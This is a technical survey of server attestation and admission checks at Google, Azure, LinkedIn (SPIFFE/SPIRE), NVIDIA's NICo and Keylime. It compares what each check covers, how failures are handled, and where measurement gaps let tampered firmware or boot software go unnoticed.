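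Other manufacturers' cards can already answer such requests. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* gives the commands for the company's BlueField network cards, which have their own management controller. One command lists all the components that can attest.

Google has a practical reason to want common interfaces. In a talk summary on the Trusted Computing Group's website, Fenner and Andersen explained that Google's data centers relied on Titan chips and proprietary interfaces, which made it hard to bring in hardware from other suppliers. The page is dated October 2026, but the summary is evidently older, since it proposes TPM features that had arrived by 2024.

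Google's paper, last updated in May 2024, directs readers who want to copy the system to Google's *PINT (Platform Integrity)*, a public collection of formats and protocols. Google had archived that project on April 11, 2024, and no longer changes it, so outsiders have less to work with than the paper suggests.

### What happens after a pass or a failure

A machine that passes the challenge receives user data and short-lived task credentials over a secure connection. The task credentials are separate from the machine credential and carry the privileges that a particular job needs. The ALTS system described earlier governs their use. Google requires these credentials for any significant action that involves a networked service.

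If a machine fails the challenge, the scheduler gives it no customer jobs, and an alert goes to the repair system. That system automatically tries to reimage the machine, installing a fresh copy of its software. The machine stays out of service until it passes a new check.

Google acknowledges that an attack can cause a failure, but says most come from bugs in software rollouts. When failures rise during a rollout, automation stops the rollout and alerts the site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running. If reimaging doesn't repair the affected machines, Google returns to the earlier software or rolls out a corrected version.

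Stopping the rollout matters because this kind of fault can affect many machines at once. Suppose Google is updating 10,000 machines in groups of 200, and the policies contain the hash of the wrong kernel build. Every machine in the first group fails. Stopping there limits the loss to 2% of the machines, whereas continuing would eventually put all of them out of use, even though none has been attacked. Reimaging wouldn't help, because it would install the same kernel and the policy would still be wrong.

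Google gives no figure for "most" and does not say whether the word refers to machines or incidents. In this example, one mistake would produce 200 failed machines, while an attacker who altered a single server would produce one. Rollout faults could therefore account for nearly all failed machines even if attacks made up a fair share of incidents.

Automatic reimaging removes malicious software from the disk, but it may also destroy evidence of how the software got there. Google does not say whether it copies the disk first.

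### When the checks happen

Google says it checks machines at defined points in their management, one of which is just before the scheduler assigns them work. It does not list the others. It publishes no interval for checks during a long job and no failure rate for the fleet or for any type of machine.

If the scheduler challenges a machine before each new job, the frequency of checks depends on the workload. A machine that receives a new job every hour would face 24 checks a day. Unless a repair, restart or other event triggered another check, a machine that spends 30 days on one AI training run might face only one at the start, and its evidence could be 30 days old by the end of the run.

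Short-lived task credentials could shorten this gap if Google required a new challenge at each of the 15 or so renewals in a 30-day job. The challenges would at least detect a kernel that Google had withdrawn since the job began. Google says that a machine receives its task credentials after a successful challenge, but does not say whether renewing them requires another.

### The same gate in AI systems

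More recent documents show that Google also applies the check to machines with its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on sensitive data from people's phones. The scheduler places the service's programs only on machines running the intended software. A machine receives workload credentials only after its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. TPUs have had the hardware protections the service needs since Trillium, the sixth generation.

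Programs in this service check each other's workload credentials before they connect, so a machine that failed attestation cannot exchange user data with the other machines.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes how servers that run in enclaves, isolated areas protected by the processor, get permission to communicate. Each server creates a key pair when it starts and sends the public key and its attestation evidence to Borg Prime, Google's central orchestrator. If the evidence is satisfactory, Borg Prime signs a token for that key. Other servers accept the token without examining the evidence, as in the passport model.

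The tokens are valid for a limited time, so servers need a reliable clock to check whether they are still valid. Google had left expiry dates off many of its older ALTS certificates because of the risk of clock faults. For these tokens, it uses a time service that is cryptographically protected against forged messages. Google's description of the service does not give the tokens' lifetime.

Anderson and colleagues call Borg Prime the "central gatekeeper" and conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee. The design cannot protect them against Google as a whole, which could make Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server. The reviewers spent 100 person-days on the project but did not examine the implementation of ALTS.

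Private AI Compute answers users' requests and does not train models. There is less public evidence about training. *Attestation in Big, Distributed Supercomputers*, a talk abstract by Andersen and Fenner, covers both kinds of work. It presents attestation as a defense against rogue insiders and against rollback attacks, which reinstall old, vulnerable software. The abstract gives no schedule for checks. The talk was for a workshop in Tokyo on February 12, 2026, and the final program from the Trusted Computing Group (2026) lists it under a Japanese title that means "Attestation in the AI era".

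The Trusted Computing Group's unsigned article of May 2026 has almost the same title as the talk and may draw on it. It discusses the consequences of a false failure in a large AI system. A machine-learning supercomputer can have hundreds of racks and thousands of TPUs, and it can't run without almost all of them. According to the group, a single faulty attestation signal could cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected.

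The number of components makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a system has 4,000 chips and no spares, and each check wrongly fails a healthy chip once in 10,000 times. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one healthy chip fails when the whole system is checked is:

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

To bring that chance down to 1%, the error rate per check would have to be about one in 400,000. Faults in the chips' roots of trust can cause a check to fail, but so can faults in any connection that carries the requests and replies. The article's stated goal is for nearly all failures to reflect real problems, at which point an operator could justify scrapping hardware that fails. In Google's 2024 account, rollout bugs caused most failures, and the first response was to reinstall the software.

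## Microsoft Azure and LinkedIn: checking boot state and checking ownership

Google's policy for a machine specifies both the individual roots of trust the machine should contain and the measurements they should report. A server can meet one of these conditions and fail the other, since an operator's own server may have booted a malicious kernel, and an intruder's server may be running an exact copy of the approved one. Microsoft's account of its Azure cloud deals mainly with checking what a server booted, while LinkedIn's account of its data centers deals with checking whether a server belongs to the operator.

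### Azure's Host Attestation Service

Azure runs on millions of servers, which Microsoft calls hosts. Microsoft adds thousands of hosts every day, and thousands of existing ones are rebooted, repaired or given a fresh installation of the operating system. Before a host joins the fleet and takes customers' work, Microsoft checks it for deliberate or accidental changes to the boot software made in the supply chain or during maintenance.

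The Host Attestation Service carries out this check. Every Azure cluster has an instance of it in a locked-down environment, alongside other services that control how a host joins. According to Microsoft, admission works roughly like this:

1. After booting, the host sends a compliance statement, using its boot log as proof of its configuration.
2. A certificate service checks where the request came from.
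3. The Host Attestation Service compares the statement with a policy that defines the secure state.
4. If the host passes, the certificate service issues credentials sealed to that host.
5. The host unseals the credentials and uses them to obtain further permissions, a few at a time.

An attacker who intercepts the credentials on the network cannot use them, because only the host that requested them can unseal them. A separate instance in each cluster presumably limits the damage from an outage or a break-in. Microsoft does not explain how it checks the machines that run the service itself.

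### What the policy rules out

Two kinds of key in the firmware determine who may change secure boot's databases of accepted and revoked signatures: the platform key at the top, and below it the key enrollment keys. Azure checks the databases and these keys, along with other settings. Microsoft gives the following as examples from a longer list:

| What Azure checks | What a correct result rules out |
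|---|---|
| Database of accepted signatures | An extra signer, whose bootloader the firmware would then accept |
| Database of revoked signatures | A missing revocation, which would let a known bad bootloader run |
| Platform key and key enrollment keys | An outsider with the authority to change either database |
| Secure boot setting | Correct databases that the firmware ignores |
| Debug controls | A production host that started with debugging enabled |
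| Code integrity policy | A host with the wrong rules for drivers and other kernel-level programs |

Checking only whether secure boot is on would not detect every malicious bootloader. An attacker who controlled the platform key could add a new signer to the accepted database, sign a malicious bootloader and start the host with secure boot on.

The debug controls matter because a debugger can have unrestricted access to memory, so whoever controls it could read customers' data or alter the running kernel. The boot measurements would not reveal such a change, so Azure refuses a host on which debugging was possible from the start.

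The code integrity policy extends some of the boot check's effect to what the host loads after boot. Secure boot covers only start-up, but a running kernel continues to load drivers. The policy specifies valid and invalid signatures for drivers and other programs with kernel access. Azure enforces it, and violations trigger an alert to the security incident response team. If the right policy is in place at boot, Microsoft therefore has some assurance about a driver that the host loads three weeks later. However, an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved driver may never need to load an unapproved one.

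### What happens when a host fails

Suppose a host arrives from the factory with secure boot switched off. Its boot log records the setting, and the Host Attestation Service detects the problem when the host attests. The rest of the fleet will not trust the host, so all communication to and from it is blocked, and an incident is opened. Staff look for the root cause and for signs of compromise. They repair the host only after finishing this analysis, and it can then try again to join.

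Google's repair system reimages a failed machine automatically, whereas Azure investigates before it repairs anything.

Azure's order of work lets investigators examine the disk before anyone overwrites it, but it is practical only if failures are rare. Suppose Azure checks 5,000 hosts a day. If one in 1,000 fails, Microsoft has five investigations to open each day. If a faulty update makes one in 20 fail, it has 250. Microsoft does not disclose its failure rate, how long an investigation usually takes, or whether it handles a fault that affects hundreds of hosts differently from a single suspicious host.

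Microsoft's undated description doesn't give the interval between checks either. It says that the service flags tampering "upon the next attestation", so a host altered just after passing one check could keep its access until the next one.

A boot log also cannot show who owns the host. PCR values depend on software and settings, so two identical servers with different owners can have the same values. Azure's certificate service checks the origin of each request, but Microsoft does not describe how it links a TPM to a particular server. LinkedIn has published more about this problem.

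### SPIFFE and SPIRE

LinkedIn's old certificate authority could check a machine only by its network name or address, according to Zeng and Zhang's *From Adoption to Innovation*, a 2025 talk about the company's data centers. Bursts of requests easily overwhelmed its hand-written server software, and the authority could not issue short-lived certificates. LinkedIn replaced it with SPIRE, open-source software that issues identities to programs.

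SPIRE implements a set of open standards called SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem that led to SPIFFE. A program needs a password to open a database. The operator can keep that password in a secure store, but then the program needs another credential to open that, and so on. Google had dealt with this internally through ALTS, and Netflix had built its own system. In 2016 Joe Beda, one of the founding engineers of the container manager Kubernetes, proposed a common standard.

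In SPIFFE, each program has a name made up of a trust domain and a path. LinkedIn, for example, has separate trust domains for production and staging, and the path identifies the application or user. A program proves its name with a signed document, either a certificate or a token. A central SPIRE server signs these documents, and a SPIRE agent on each machine hands them out after two checks.

In SPIRE's node attestation, the server establishes which machine an agent is running on. According to Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, the evidence may be a document from a cloud provider, a secret that the operator installed at deployment or a proof from a TPM. This is a broad use of the word "attestation", since a machine can pass without reporting any boot measurements.

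In workload attestation, the agent establishes which program on its machine is requesting an identity. It gets the program's properties from the operating system or the container software rather than asking the program for a password. Avirneni (2025) explains in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* that these properties can include the location of the program's file, its Kubernetes account or the hash of its container image. If the properties match an entry that the operator has registered, the program receives its identity.

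### How LinkedIn establishes that a machine is its own

LinkedIn runs SPIRE in regional clusters. Each cluster has five server instances and supports up to 50,000 nodes (the machines that run agents). The agents use a TPM where the machine has one. Zeng and Zhang do not say what share of the machines have a TPM or how LinkedIn identifies the rest.

A TPM manufacturer's certificate would not be enough, because an attacker can buy a server with a genuine TPM, and its certificate will be valid too. LinkedIn therefore begins before the machine has ever run:

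1. Before anyone switches the machine on, LinkedIn records its site, cabinet, network switch and switch port in an asset database.
2. LinkedIn uses the recorded location to identify the machine as one that it manages. It then registers the public half of the TPM's endorsement key in a second database, which contains only managed machines.
3. When the SPIRE agent requests a certificate, LinkedIn checks that the machine's TPM holds the private half of a registered endorsement key.
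4. LinkedIn checks that the same TPM holds the agent's own private key.
5. The agent signs its certificate request with that private key, and the resulting certificate works only with the key in that TPM.

Suppose the asset database lists a new server at port 14 of a switch in cabinet 7. When a machine first appears there, LinkedIn registers its TPM key. An intruder connects another server to port 15, which has no entry in the asset database. That server's key is not in the database of managed machines, so it gets no certificate, even if its TPM came from the same factory. To get the key registered, the intruder would have to swap the two servers before the first start, which requires physical access to the cabinet.

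The last two steps also limit what an intruder can do later. If the agent's private key cannot leave the TPM, an intruder who takes over the server can use the key there but cannot copy it to another computer. Such copying may be possible at Google.

LinkedIn made a different choice for the key that signs everyone's certificates. Its root key is in a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys and signs with them. Each SPIRE server unlocks the module with a PIN that its TPM protects and obtains a signing certificate for its trust domain. The server keeps the corresponding signing key in ordinary memory because signing each certificate in the module or the TPM would have been too slow. An attacker who could read that memory could issue certificates in the name of any machine or program in the domain, so LinkedIn runs these servers on isolated, hardened machines.

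LinkedIn issues some certificates without checking the machine. Agents are a poor fit for short-lived jobs, computers that do not run Linux and environments that a cloud provider manages, so LinkedIn built a service that issues certificates without an agent in these cases. A GitHub job, for instance, presents a signed token that identifies it.

### Ownership without integrity

LinkedIn's procedure shows that a request comes from a genuine TPM in a machine the company owns. It does not show what that machine booted. In the toy example, an approved boot leaves the register at 420 and an altered bootloader leaves it at 451. The table shows how three machines, all with genuine TPMs, would fare under different checks:

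| Machine | Manufacturer's certificate only | LinkedIn's registered key | Boot measurements only | Registered key and boot measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's server, register at 420 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| LinkedIn's server, register at 451 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Intruder's server with a copy of the approved software, register at 420 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

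The second row matters because workload attestation relies on the operating system. Suppose the altered bootloader has started a malicious kernel. The attacker runs a program that requests an identity, and the agent queries the kernel about the program. The kernel can falsely report that the program has the properties of a payment service. If LinkedIn has registered that service to run on this server, the agent gives the attacker a valid certificate in the service's name. Both of SPIRE's checks have succeeded, and other machines have no basis for rejecting the certificate.

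Zeng and Zhang list measured boot as future work, which would add integrity to the authenticity and ownership that LinkedIn already checks. They do not explain why ownership came first, but one likely reason is that it takes less upkeep. A TPM key changes only when somebody replaces the hardware, while the reference values for a boot change with every new kernel or firmware release. A mistake in those values would lock out healthy machines, as Google's experience with software rollouts shows.

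### Joining SPIRE to an integrity checker

SPIRE accepts plug-ins for node attestation, so an operator can add an integrity check without replacing the rest of the system. Red Hat's *SPIFFE/SPIRE and Keylime* (2025) describes an experimental plug-in that connects SPIRE to Keylime, the open-source attestation tool. The operator could then allow only machines with an approved boot to run programs that reach production services.

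Both SPIRE and Keylime have an agent on the machine and a server elsewhere. When the machine comes online, they go through these steps:

1. The SPIRE agent obtains the machine's Keylime identifier from the local Keylime agent and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The SPIRE server checks with Keylime's servers that this machine is registered and currently passes its policy.
3. The SPIRE server sends a nonce.
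4. The Keylime agent has the TPM sign a quote that contains the nonce, and the SPIRE agent returns it.
5. Keylime's verifier validates the quote for the SPIRE server.
6. The SPIRE server gives the agent the certificates it needs to issue identities on that machine.

Without the nonce, a malicious machine could send a healthy machine's identifier and benefit from that machine's good record. Red Hat says the exchange prevents this, but its description does not mention linking the quote to the SPIRE agent's own key, as LinkedIn does. If there is no such link, a malicious machine might be able to forward the nonce to a healthy machine and return that machine's quote.

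The handshake happens when the machine comes online, although Red Hat presents the combination as a way to base access on a machine's state in real time. After that, the SPIRE agent keeps the result and uses it whenever a program requests a certificate. Red Hat does not describe how the SPIRE server would be notified if Keylime detected a problem after the machine had passed. SPIRE generally lets short-lived credentials expire instead of revoking them, as Segat notes, so the machine might keep its access until its agent next had to go through node attestation.

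Red Hat published the work in January 2025 but did not offer it as a supported product. Segat still called the plug-in experimental in 2026.

### Proposals for attestation in workload tokens

With SPIRE, as with Google's ALTS, a program that receives a request has to trust that the issuer checked the caller's machine. Several 2026 proposals to the IETF would give the issuer or the recipient more evidence.

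The IETF has a working group on identities for programs. Its draft architecture, *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), treats attestation as one optional way to provide a program with credentials and prescribes no method. The more specific proposals come from individuals. The group had not adopted the drafts on workload tokens as of June 2026, when the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page listed them as related documents.

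The proposal closest to LinkedIn's situation would strengthen the check made before a credential is issued. In *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*, Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that machine attestation often confirms only that the machine has a valid TPM, so it might still pass if an attacker replaced the identity agent's program file. Under their design, a single TPM quote would cover the boot registers, the hash of the agent's program file and evidence of the machine's location. The issuer would grant or renew credentials only if all three were acceptable. The draft's public reference implementation uses SPIRE and Keylime.

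Location in this draft means a geographic area, such as a country that certain data must legally stay in. The evidence can come from a satellite navigation receiver or a mobile network. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the quote, because the TPM signs whatever position the receiver reports, and an attacker can send the receiver false signals. LinkedIn's record of a cabinet and switch port depends on the company's own staff and wiring, so it would be of little use to an outsider.

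*Carrying Remote Attestation Evidence in Workload Identity Tokens (WIT)* (Liu, Zhu and Jin, 2026) proposes putting measurements into the token that a program presents with its requests. The recipient could compare them with its own policy in less than a millisecond. For a sensitive operation, such as a financial transaction, it could follow a link in the token to the full evidence and check the hardware's signature itself. If it only compares the measurements with its policy, it has to trust that the issuer verified them before signing the token.

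The measurements describe the program's environment when the issuer created the token, so the draft recommends short lifetimes. The token in its example is valid for an hour, during which a program that sends 1,000 requests a second would make 3.6 million requests based on one set of measurements. The draft covers only programs in hardware-protected environments such as enclaves, so an ordinary server with a TPM would not qualify. It defines a measurement format for only one type of environment, Intel's TDX. This version dates from March 2026 and had an expiry date of September 26, 2026.

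In *WIMSE Workload Attestation*, Reddy and Ritz (2026) propose replacing the hourly snapshot with evidence for every request. The caller would send its usual identity token, a proof that it holds the matching private key, and either fresh evidence or a verifier's result. The request's unique number would serve as the nonce, so nobody could reuse the evidence for another request. At 1,000 requests a second, the caller would have to produce 3.6 million pieces of evidence an hour, each with a new signature over the same boot measurements.

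All this information would travel in the request headers because many data centers place a proxy between programs. The proxy ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so evidence tied to the first connection would not reach the recipient. A malicious proxy could still remove the headers, so Reddy and Ritz say that a recipient whose policy requires attestation must reject any request without it.

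Stolen credentials are a separate problem, because many tokens work from any computer. In *Transitive Attestation for Sovereign Workloads*, Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose that a program also prove which machine it is on. The recipient would send a nonce, and the identity agent on the caller's machine would sign it after checking that the program was running there. A thief who copied the program's key to another computer could not obtain that signature. The draft leaves the integrity of the agent and its machine to other checks. An attacker who controlled the agent could make it sign a valid proof for a program running anywhere.

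## NVIDIA Infra Controller: admitting servers to AI clusters

Google, Microsoft and LinkedIn built their admission checks for their own data centers, while NVIDIA publishes software that other companies can run in theirs. NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) manages bare-metal servers, which are physical machines that a tenant rents whole and controls. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes it as software for infrastructure operators and the company's cloud partners. It finds new servers, updates their firmware, keeps tenants' networks apart and wipes each machine before the next tenant gets it. It runs below Kubernetes and other job schedulers, so it controls which servers are fit to rent out, but not which jobs run on them.

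NICo is open source. Its code repository moved from NVIDIA's GitHub organization to one called dsx-ai-factory on September 4, 2026, according to *NICo*, the front page of NVIDIA's documentation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list version 2.2 as current, 2.1 as in maintenance, and 2.0 and earlier as end of life.

One design principle in NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities* is to treat every host as untrustworthy by default. However, boot attestation is off by default, according to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, and an operator has to enable it for each site. An AI cluster that runs NICo may therefore have no boot attestation. NVIDIA does not publish how many operators turn it on.

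### From discovery to certificates

NICo first contacts a new server through its baseboard management controller. It compares the server's parts with the expected list and brings the main firmware and the management controller's firmware up to the site's baseline. It quarantines any server that it cannot update. NICo then sets up the server's data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. If attestation is on, the next steps, as described in NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, are:

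1. The server boots a discovery image, a temporary system that contains an agent called scout.
2. Scout calls the controller to register the machine.
3. The controller replies with a challenge.
4. Scout uses the TPM to solve the challenge, then returns the answer with the PCR values.
5. The controller checks the answer and compares the PCR values with approved ones. If everything is in order, it issues the certificates that scout needs for all further communication.

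Scout also sends the TPM's endorsement certificate, which the controller checks against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. NICo typically shows a download link for the manufacturer's certificate, but NVIDIA deliberately left the installation to an administrator, who should confirm that the source is reputable. If an attacker got a false manufacturer's certificate installed, a program imitating a TPM might pass the check.

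A machine that fails gets no certificates, so Scout can make only the few calls that don't require them, such as another attempt to register. It retries once a minute for up to ten years. Tenants can't rent the machine in the meantime, but once an administrator approves its measurements, the next attempt should succeed.

The certificates go to scout, not to the tenant's programs. NICo later starts installing the tenant's operating system but does not manage it after it boots. The PCR values that NICo checks therefore cover the server's firmware and the discovery image but, unlike Google's, not the kernel that runs the work. An AI company could train a model on servers running a modified kernel without changing the result of NICo's check.

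### Reference values from the first boot

NICo uses what NVIDIA calls "trust on first use". It treats a machine as clean when it first reports, and uses the values from that report as the reference values for later boots. Google instead uses its own records to derive each machine's policy.

In the toy example, if the bootloader was altered before the machine first reported, the reference value becomes 451 instead of 420. The altered machine then passes every check, and repairing it would make it fail.

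Despite the method's name, NICo does not accept the first report automatically. Without an approval, every machine on a new site fails the check. An administrator can promote one machine's report to a set of reference values, or approve a machine or type of machine in advance, either once or permanently. The administrator still has no independent source for the correct values unless a supplier provides one.

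Reference values apply to a type of machine, which NICo defines by its manufacturer, product name and firmware version. NVIDIA's example is a Lenovo ThinkSystem SR670 V2 with version U8E122J-1.51. Suppose an operator receives 500 identical servers and approves the report from one of them. The controller compares the other 499 with that report, so tampering with one of them would probably show up as a mismatch. If the approved server was altered, most of the others would fail, which should make the administrator suspicious. But if someone altered all 500 in the same way before delivery, they would all pass.

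An operator can also export the reference values from one site and import them at another. A server at the new site must then match machines the operator already uses, even on its first boot. This helps only if the earlier machines were clean, but to get a tampered server past the check, an attacker would have to have altered both deliveries in the same way.

### Choosing which registers count

The operator chooses which PCRs to include in the reference values. NVIDIA illustrates the choice with the event log of a Dell server, which shows what each register covered:

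| Register | What the Dell log recorded there |
|---|---|
| PCR 0 | The earliest firmware code and its version |
| PCR 1 | Firmware settings and boot order |
| PCR 2 | 29 drivers that the firmware loaded |
| PCR 3 and PCR 6 | Only a marker that separates boot phases |
| PCR 4 | Boot programs, including the discovery image |
| PCR 5 | The handover from the firmware to the operating system |
| PCR 7 | Secure boot settings and protection against direct memory access |
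| PCR 8 to PCR 10 | The discovery image's name, its load options and another marker |
| PCR 11 | The kernel, its options and the initial file system |

PCR 7 recorded that secure boot was disabled. It also recorded that protection against direct memory access was off, so a malicious device attached to the server might have been able to change its memory during start-up. NVIDIA does not say whether a controller accepted this machine.

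NICo could accept a server with secure boot off, because it checks whether the registers match earlier values, not whether the settings are safe. If an administrator approved this server's report with PCR 7 included, another server of the same type with secure boot off would match. If somebody then turned secure boot on, PCR 7 would change and the safer server would fail the check until an administrator approved the new value. Azure would refuse a server with secure boot off the first time it reported.

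The other difficulty is that some registers change often for harmless reasons. NVIDIA recommends measured boot mainly for stable environments and advises operators to study past reports before deciding which registers to include. Leaving out a register saves work, but operators then miss every change recorded there.

The number of approvals can grow quickly because NICo compares whole sets of register values. Suppose one type of server has three acceptable boot orders, each giving a different value for PCR 1, and the operator uses four versions of the discovery image, each giving a different value for PCR 11. If any boot order can occur with any image, the operator has to approve 3 × 4 = 12 sets. Garrett's method judges each log entry separately, so it would need only 3 + 4 = 7 approvals.

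### Approving every report automatically

Every machine on a new site fails attestation until someone approves reference values, so NVIDIA provides a command that admits them all. The command creates a permanent, site-wide rule under which the controller approves every report and creates reference values from PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6.

Suppose PCR 0 holds 412 on a clean server, and the controller has already approved that value. An attacker changes the firmware, and the server now reports 413:

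1. The controller looks for a matching set of reference values and finds none.
2. It finds the rule that approves every machine.
3. It creates a new set of reference values containing 413.
4. The server matches the new set and passes.

NVIDIA calls this "accept anything" attestation and warns that it enforces no particular value. The rule may also have an effect after the operator removes it. The set containing 413 is still in the database, so other servers of the same type could pass with the altered firmware until an administrator finds and withdraws that set. NICo supports such withdrawals, and NVIDIA's *ManagedHostState*, a reference page on machine states, lists separate failure causes for retired and revoked measurements.

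The four registers would be a weak choice even without automatic approval. PCRs 3 and 6 held only markers in the Dell log, and PCR 5 recorded only that the handover took place. PCR 0 would reveal a change to the earliest firmware, but the check would miss changes to a driver, the discovery image, the kernel or the secure boot setting. NVIDIA says measured boot in NICo is meant to verify that the discovery image stays the same, but none of the four registers covers it.

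Under the rule, the server still has to solve the challenge with a genuine TPM. The check is then equivalent to the manufacturer's certificate check in the LinkedIn comparison, which an intruder's server could pass. NICo uses a separate list of expected machines to decide which machines belong on the site. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, an older handbook, the list identifies servers by the network hardware addresses of their management controllers and includes the controllers' factory passwords. Such an address is easier to imitate than a TPM key, and NVIDIA does not describe a registry of TPM keys like LinkedIn's.

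A regulator who learns that a site has attestation enabled would therefore still need to see its approval rules and the registers it includes.

### When the check repeats

NICo runs its measured boot check when a server first joins a site and each time a tenant releases it. It also runs the check if a server's attestation status changes while the server is ready and waiting for a tenant.

The check on release matters because the previous tenant had full control of the operating system, perhaps for months. NICo erases the drives, verifies that a request to overwrite the server's memory is in place, resets the InfiniBand network devices and, where the hardware allows, clears the TPM. It then repeats the attestation and checks the firmware again. A changed PCR could reveal malicious code in the main firmware, which erasing the drives would not remove. NICo also locks the firmware settings during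 the rental to make the firmware harder to tamper with.

Between admission and release, NICo collects no boot measurements from the server. Scout, which collects the PCR values, runs only before NICo assigns the server to a tenant. NVIDIA lists no check for restarts during a rental either.

Suppose a tenant rents a cluster for a 90-day training run. The agent on each DPU contacts the controller every 30 seconds, or about 259,000 times during the run. These contacts cover network settings and the DPU's own condition, but don't include a new boot measurement from the server. If the tenant got around the lock and altered the main firmware on day 2, NICo's measured boot could not detect the change until the end of the run, 88 days later. Servers rented to the same company for two years could go that long without a check.

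Long rentals also delay firmware fixes. NICo schedules updates to the main firmware and the management controller only for servers without a tenant. If researchers discover a vulnerability on day 10, a server in this example would normally keep the old firmware for another 80 days. Withdrawing the old reference values could send an idle server back for measurement, but NVIDIA doesn't describe this happening to occupied servers.

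### DPUs, GPUs and other firmware

NICo's measured boot does not cover DPUs, because they have no TPM. This is a significant gap, since NICo relies on the DPU to keep tenants' Ethernet traffic separate. An attacker who changed the DPU's software might break that separation without changing the server's PCR values.

NVIDIA also warns that measured boot is unsuitable for tracking changes to firmware outside UEFI, the standard type of main firmware on servers. The firmware of a GPU or management controller can therefore change without affecting the check. NICo keeps an inventory of firmware versions, but a version number is weaker evidence than a signed measurement because malicious firmware can report the expected number. Version 2.1 added alerts for missing GPUs, which help detect a removed or broken GPU but not altered firmware on one that is present.

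NICo can also request signed measurements without depending on the server's TPM. NVIDIA's *Redfish Endpoints Reference* includes calls that NICo can use to list the components that support SPDM, fetch their certificates and request the measurements. This method could cover DPUs, since BlueField cards have their own roots of trust. NVIDIA says that one of these stores measurements related to the card's Arm processor.

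The reference page on machine states lists SPDM as an attestation mode alongside measured boot, and includes an SPDM measurement before NICo assigns a server to a tenant. That would add a check at the start of each rental, but not during it. NVIDIA does not explain which components this mode covers, where their reference values come from or whether the mode is on by default.

The documentation therefore does not show that NICo attests GPU firmware. GPUs may be among the components that answer SPDM requests, but the page on machine states mentions them only as a type of firmware update. NVIDIA has a way to attest GPUs outside NICo, and the results listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include checks on reference files for the GPU's firmware and driver. NICo's documentation does not list those results as a condition for admitting a server.

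## Keylime and IBM Cloud: checking machines again while they run

With NVIDIA's software, a server can go through a 90-day rental without a new boot measurement. Keylime, the open-source attestation tool that Red Hat connected to SPIRE, also checks servers after admission. By default it waits two seconds between checks, and a server that fails can lose access within seconds.

Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed Keylime for customers who rent cloud servers and do not want to rely fully on the provider's security. In *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud*, Schear, Cable and colleagues (2016) aimed for Keylime to react within one second when a server's software departs from the policy, even with thousands of servers. A community of developers now maintains Keylime, and the documentation for version 7.14.2 (Keylime, 2026) gives the current procedures and default settings.

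### Keylime's four parts

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | On the server under attestation | Gets quotes from the TPM and collects the logs |
| Registrar | On a separate machine | Records the attestation key of each server's TPM |
| Verifier | On a separate machine | Requests quotes and compares them with the policy |
| Tenant | On an administrator's computer | Adds and removes servers and sets their policies |

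The tenant is a command-line program, not a customer who rents servers, so "management tool" is a clearer name for it.

Before the registrar records an attestation key, it confirms that the key is in the same TPM as a valid endorsement key. A server with a genuine TPM passes this step no matter what software it booted. The boot check comes next, when the server needs its secrets.

### Admission with a split key

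A new server needs secrets before it can do useful work, such as the key to an encrypted disk or a certificate for the network. In the 2016 design, the customer encrypts these secrets with a random key, K, and sends the encrypted package to the server through the cloud provider, which cannot read it. The server then has to obtain K:

1. The management tool picks a random number V, as long as K, and computes U = K ⊕ V. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.
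2. The tool sends V to the verifier, along with the server's policy, and keeps U.
3. The server's agent creates a temporary key pair and extends a hash of the public key into PCR 16.
4. The tool requests a quote that covers PCR 16. If the registrar recognizes the TPM, the tool encrypts U with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.
5. The verifier requests its own quote, which also covers the boot measurements. If they match the policy, it sends V, encrypted in the same way.
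6. The server computes U ⊕ V, which gives K, and decrypts the package.

Suppose K is 1101 and V is 0110, which makes U 1011. An attacker who steals only U or only V learns nothing about K, because all 16 possible keys are still equally likely.

Schear and colleagues compare the procedure to unlocking a laptop that requires both a password and an approved boot. U acts as the password, showing that the customer meant to start this server. The verifier cannot unlock a server by itself, and a server with the wrong kernel never receives V.

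PCR 16 also protects against a relay attack, which Google's and Red Hat's descriptions do not rule out. If a malicious server forwarded the verifier's nonce to a healthy server, the healthy server's quote would contain the hash of its temporary key. The verifier would encrypt V with that key, and the malicious server could not decrypt V.

After decrypting the package, the server stores U in its TPM but discards K and V, so it has to pass the verifier's check again after every restart to get V. It can't recover its secrets while the verifier is down, whereas a Google server can open its sealed credential without contacting anyone.

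### Repeated checks and revocation

After admission, the verifier keeps requesting quotes, each with a new nonce. With a two-second pause between requests, it can make up to 43,200 checks a day. But by default it evaluates the boot log only once, presumably because the log doesn't change until the next restart. The default policy for that log is "accept-all", so an operator has to write a stricter one before the check can reject a bad boot.

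If a server doesn't answer, the verifier tries again up to five times by default, waiting longer each time. This avoids false alarms from brief network faults, but an attacker could gain time by blocking the replies.

Most services do not understand TPM quotes, so a failed check would not affect them without some further link. Schear and colleagues provided this link with an ordinary certificate authority. A server receives its certificate from this authority in the encrypted package and uses it like any other certificate. When a check fails, the verifier notifies the authority, which revokes the certificate and can alert other services. The researchers connected Keylime to several existing programs, including:

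- IPsec, which encrypts traffic between servers. The other servers can drop their connections to the failed one.
- Puppet, which distributes configuration settings. It can stop sending them to the failed server.
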